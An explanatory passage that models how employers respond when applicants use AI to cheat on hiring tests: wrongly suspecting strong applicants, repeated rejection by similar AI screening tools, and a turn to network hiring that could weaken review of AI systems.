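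The employer loses more if it suspects the strongest applicants, which is quite possible. Among the researchers who had noticed AI-written answers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 64% cited unusually fast work as a sign and 43% cited writing that was too fluent or generic. Good applicants may also write quickly and fluently. If the employer wrongly rejected half of the 100 best applicants and hired the other half, the expected performance of its hires would fall to 0.70. That is still far better than 0.39, the figure when 30 average applicants cheat successfully, so an employer that cares only about performance may prefer to be too suspicious.

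An applicant can normally try elsewhere, but that helps less if employers use similar software. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants still got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, because several can correctly recognize the same weak CV. But if screening tools also mistake the same honest writing for AI output, the same people could be rejected repeatedly.

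Employers may also stop advertising openly and hire people they or their staff already know. By the formula for a test's value, a smaller pool reduces the benefit of testing even if nobody cheats. Suppose an employer fills its 50 posts from 200 contacts who are no better on average than the 1,000 open applicants. Its hires would then average 0.51 standard deviations above the applicant mean instead of 0.83. To make up the difference, the contacts would have to perform about a third of a standard deviation better on average than the open applicants. But 0.51 is still more than the 0.39 expected from testing open applicants when the test isn't secure, so hiring through personal networks can make sense for an employer that can't secure its test.

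The harm to oversight may be greater than those averages suggest. An employer that relied on contacts would probably have missed the new graduates Anthropic found through its original take-home test. People who trained or worked together may also have learned to look for the same errors, which would make them more likely to miss the same ones. A reviewer who got the job through a friend on the team that built the system may find it awkward to reject that team's work.
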